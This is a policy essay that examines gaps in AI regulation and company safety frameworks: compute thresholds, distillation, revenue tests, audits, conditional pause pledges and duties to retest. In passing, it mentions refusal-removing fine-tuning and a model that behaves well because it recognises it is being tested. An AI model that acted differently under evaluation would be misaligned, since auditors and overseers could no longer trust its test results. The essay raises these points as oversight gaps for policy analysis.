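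Suppose training a model with a capability that worries a government takes 10^26 operations today, and the number required falls by a factor of 3 each year. In two years, it will take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. If the leading models use 10^27 by then, a threshold meant to identify them should rise to about 10^27, while one meant to catch the dangerous capability should fall to about 10^25. A single threshold cannot serve both purposes, because the two values differ by a factor of almost 100.

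California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53, which states that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary. The EU AI Act is less clear. Its Recital 111, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjustments for better algorithms and hardware, which suggests a lower threshold, but Article 51 says the threshold should reflect the state of the art. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that systemic risk in the Act serves less as a concrete threshold than as a stand-in for uncertainty about these models. That makes it very hard to check whether 10^25 is a valid proxy, because there is no agreement on what it should measure.

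### Computation that the laws don't count

A threshold on training computation doesn't count the computation a model uses while it answers. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, including letting a model work through more intermediate steps before it answers. The state laws cover some of these techniques, since their definition of training includes reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. But giving a finished model ten hours for a problem instead of ten minutes may sharply raise its capability without changing the amount of computation counted toward the threshold.

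Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, creates another gap. If the large model took 10^26 operations to train and the small one 10^24, the small one is far below every threshold in the table, though it may have inherited much of what made the large one dangerous. The guidelines described by Technology's Legal Edge keep smaller variants within the EU's general rules if the larger model qualified, but being covered by those rules is not the same as being treated as a systemic risk. Epoch AI suggests that most progress in software efficiency may come from better data. Some of that data could come from other models, in which case the efficiency rates above would already include the effect of distillation.

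Computation thresholds in AI laws can miss fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals, because it needs only a tiny fraction of any of the limits below. In the EU, a company that modifies a systemic-risk model takes on the provider's duties if it uses more than about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold for such models, according to Out-Law News. The EU's AI Office knew of no modification that large when it set the rule. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a similar limit of 3 × 10^25, according to a California Assembly analysis. SB 53 has no separate limit for modifications. It applies to developers who have themselves used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a group that downloads a frontier model and removes its refusals does not count as a frontier developer.

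### Why use such a crude number

Still, a compute threshold has advantages over any test of behaviour. Under SB 53, when the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it should prefer tests that let developers know before training whether the law will apply to them, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. A refusal rate fails the first requirement because it can only be measured on a finished model. It also does poorly on the other two because it changes with the scaffold, the judge and the answer format.

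A compute threshold also doesn't have to measure risk precisely if it only decides who must carry out further tests. This is the strongest defence of the threshold, and it explains why Recital 111 provides for benchmarks and other indicators alongside it. Missing a dangerous model is much worse than including a harmless one, because the dangerous model may never get the tests that would have revealed the danger, whereas the harmless one only creates some paperwork for its developer. A threshold used this way should therefore be lower than the best estimate of the compute at which models become dangerous, and the efficiency table supports a generous margin.

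Defenders also point out that governments can change the threshold. In the EU, the Commission can do this through a delegated act, which is much easier than passing a new law. But this power protects people only if the Commission uses it, and in July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25 operations, the same as in 2024. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^24 operations could by then match the capability that the threshold represented in 2024. The Commission may have had good reasons to wait, such as wanting to follow only the leading models.

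Changing the number is harder in the three states. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature then has to enact. SB 1047 would have let a state agency set the amount of computation from 2027, but SB 53 dropped that option.

### Revenue and audits

A revenue threshold avoids some of these problems. Accountants can check it, it doesn't depend on algorithms, and it spares small companies. Under the state laws, however, a developer counts as a large frontier developer only if it exceeds both the revenue and compute thresholds. The revenue test can therefore exempt more models, but it can't cover any that the compute test misses.

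The revenue limit fails in scenarios unrelated to efficiency. Suppose a well-funded company releases a frontier model in 2028, the year its revenue grows from $100 million to $2 billion. Because its 2027 revenue was below the limit, throughout 2028 it has only the lighter duties that apply to all frontier developers. It becomes a large developer in January 2029, and in Illinois its duty to arrange an audit starts 90 days later. A developer that gives its model away could stay below the limit permanently.

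Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Its governor signed the law on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state regulation of AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). California's legislature considered a similar requirement but removed it to address opponents' concerns, according to an Assembly committee analysis.

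The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor, who gets access to unredacted documents, reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency reports.

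This should make it harder for a developer to publish a good framework and then ignore it. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed its rules, not whether the rules measure the right thing, so an audit can miss a metric that has become outdated. Suppose a framework requires a 95% refusal rate in chat, and the company sells the model as an agent with tools. The developer could pass the chat test and get a clean audit, although Rodríguez and colleagues found that models refuse far less often once they have tools. The Act also doesn't require the auditor to repeat any test, so a model that behaved well because it recognised the test would pass too.

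### The same result under a company's own policy

Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Most of these companies can change their frameworks at any time. Even the three state laws allow changes, as long as the developer publishes any material change and a justification for it within 30 days.

If tests suggested that a new model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing until its safeguards against this were ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The same test result can therefore lead to a pause one month but not the next, because another company has released an equally capable model in between.

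The change was smaller than it may look, because the 2024 version already had a footnote saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed the same capability threshold without equivalent ones. That exception now shapes the main rule. Version 3.0 replaces the old pledge with published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers a similar situation. If another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for those capabilities. It must confirm that the other developer has done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce it and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

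Both companies give much the same reason. A developer that holds back alone gives up influence, and the danger remains if a less careful company supplies the same capability. This is right in narrow cases. For example, if anyone can download a model that explains how to make a particular weapon, another company's refusal to explain it prevents very little harm.

Critics say these policies have lost the one feature that made them worth having, and Transformer titled its article on Anthropic's revision *The end of voluntary pauses*. A promise that lapses when competitors catch up is weakest under intense competition, when companies have the most reason to cut corners. The conditions in OpenAI's clause help, but they still allow it to weaken its safeguards substantially. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 60%, OpenAI could drop to 65%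 and still be more protective than the rival. If ten developers each conclude that their own contribution to the risk is too small to matter, their combined contribution may still matter a great deal.

Outsiders used to be able to predict from a threshold what a company would do if a model crossed it. Under a conditional promise, they also need to know how far ahead the company thinks it is, which no safety test measures and the company judges for itself. Anthropic might fairly answer that an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one that it would break under pressure.

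### Duties to test again

If a score depends on test conditions, a rule that relies on it should require a new test when those conditions change. Laws in California, New York and Illinois only partly do this. They require a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments before or when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Each developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

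These duties apply when a developer changes the model. A developer that puts an unchanged model into a new scaffold, gives it access to email or sells it in another country has not obviously done so. *Safety Under Scaffolding* recommends testing each configuration separately, but none of the three laws requires this. The laws do require developers to send the state summaries of any assessments of risks from internal use, by default every three months, but they do not clearly require new assessments.

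The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer. Signatories agree to update their safety report on a model if the report's justification no longer holds, for example because the model has gained new tools, uses more computation to answer, or is now used in very different products. The scaffold and tool experiments would suggest roughly the same list of changes.

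Company policies can also be more specific than the state laws. OpenAI's 2025 framework applies again if a significant change in deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights, means that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Anthropic's 2024 policy required a full new assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which adjusts computation for better algorithms, or after six months of accumulated improvements. With raw computation unchanged, efficiency gains would reach the fourfold limit in about 15 months if efficiency tripled each year, and in six months if it rose 16-fold each year. A legal threshold based on effective compute would also keep pace with algorithms, but outsiders would find it far harder to verify, because the adjustment depends on an efficiency rate that researchers disagree about.
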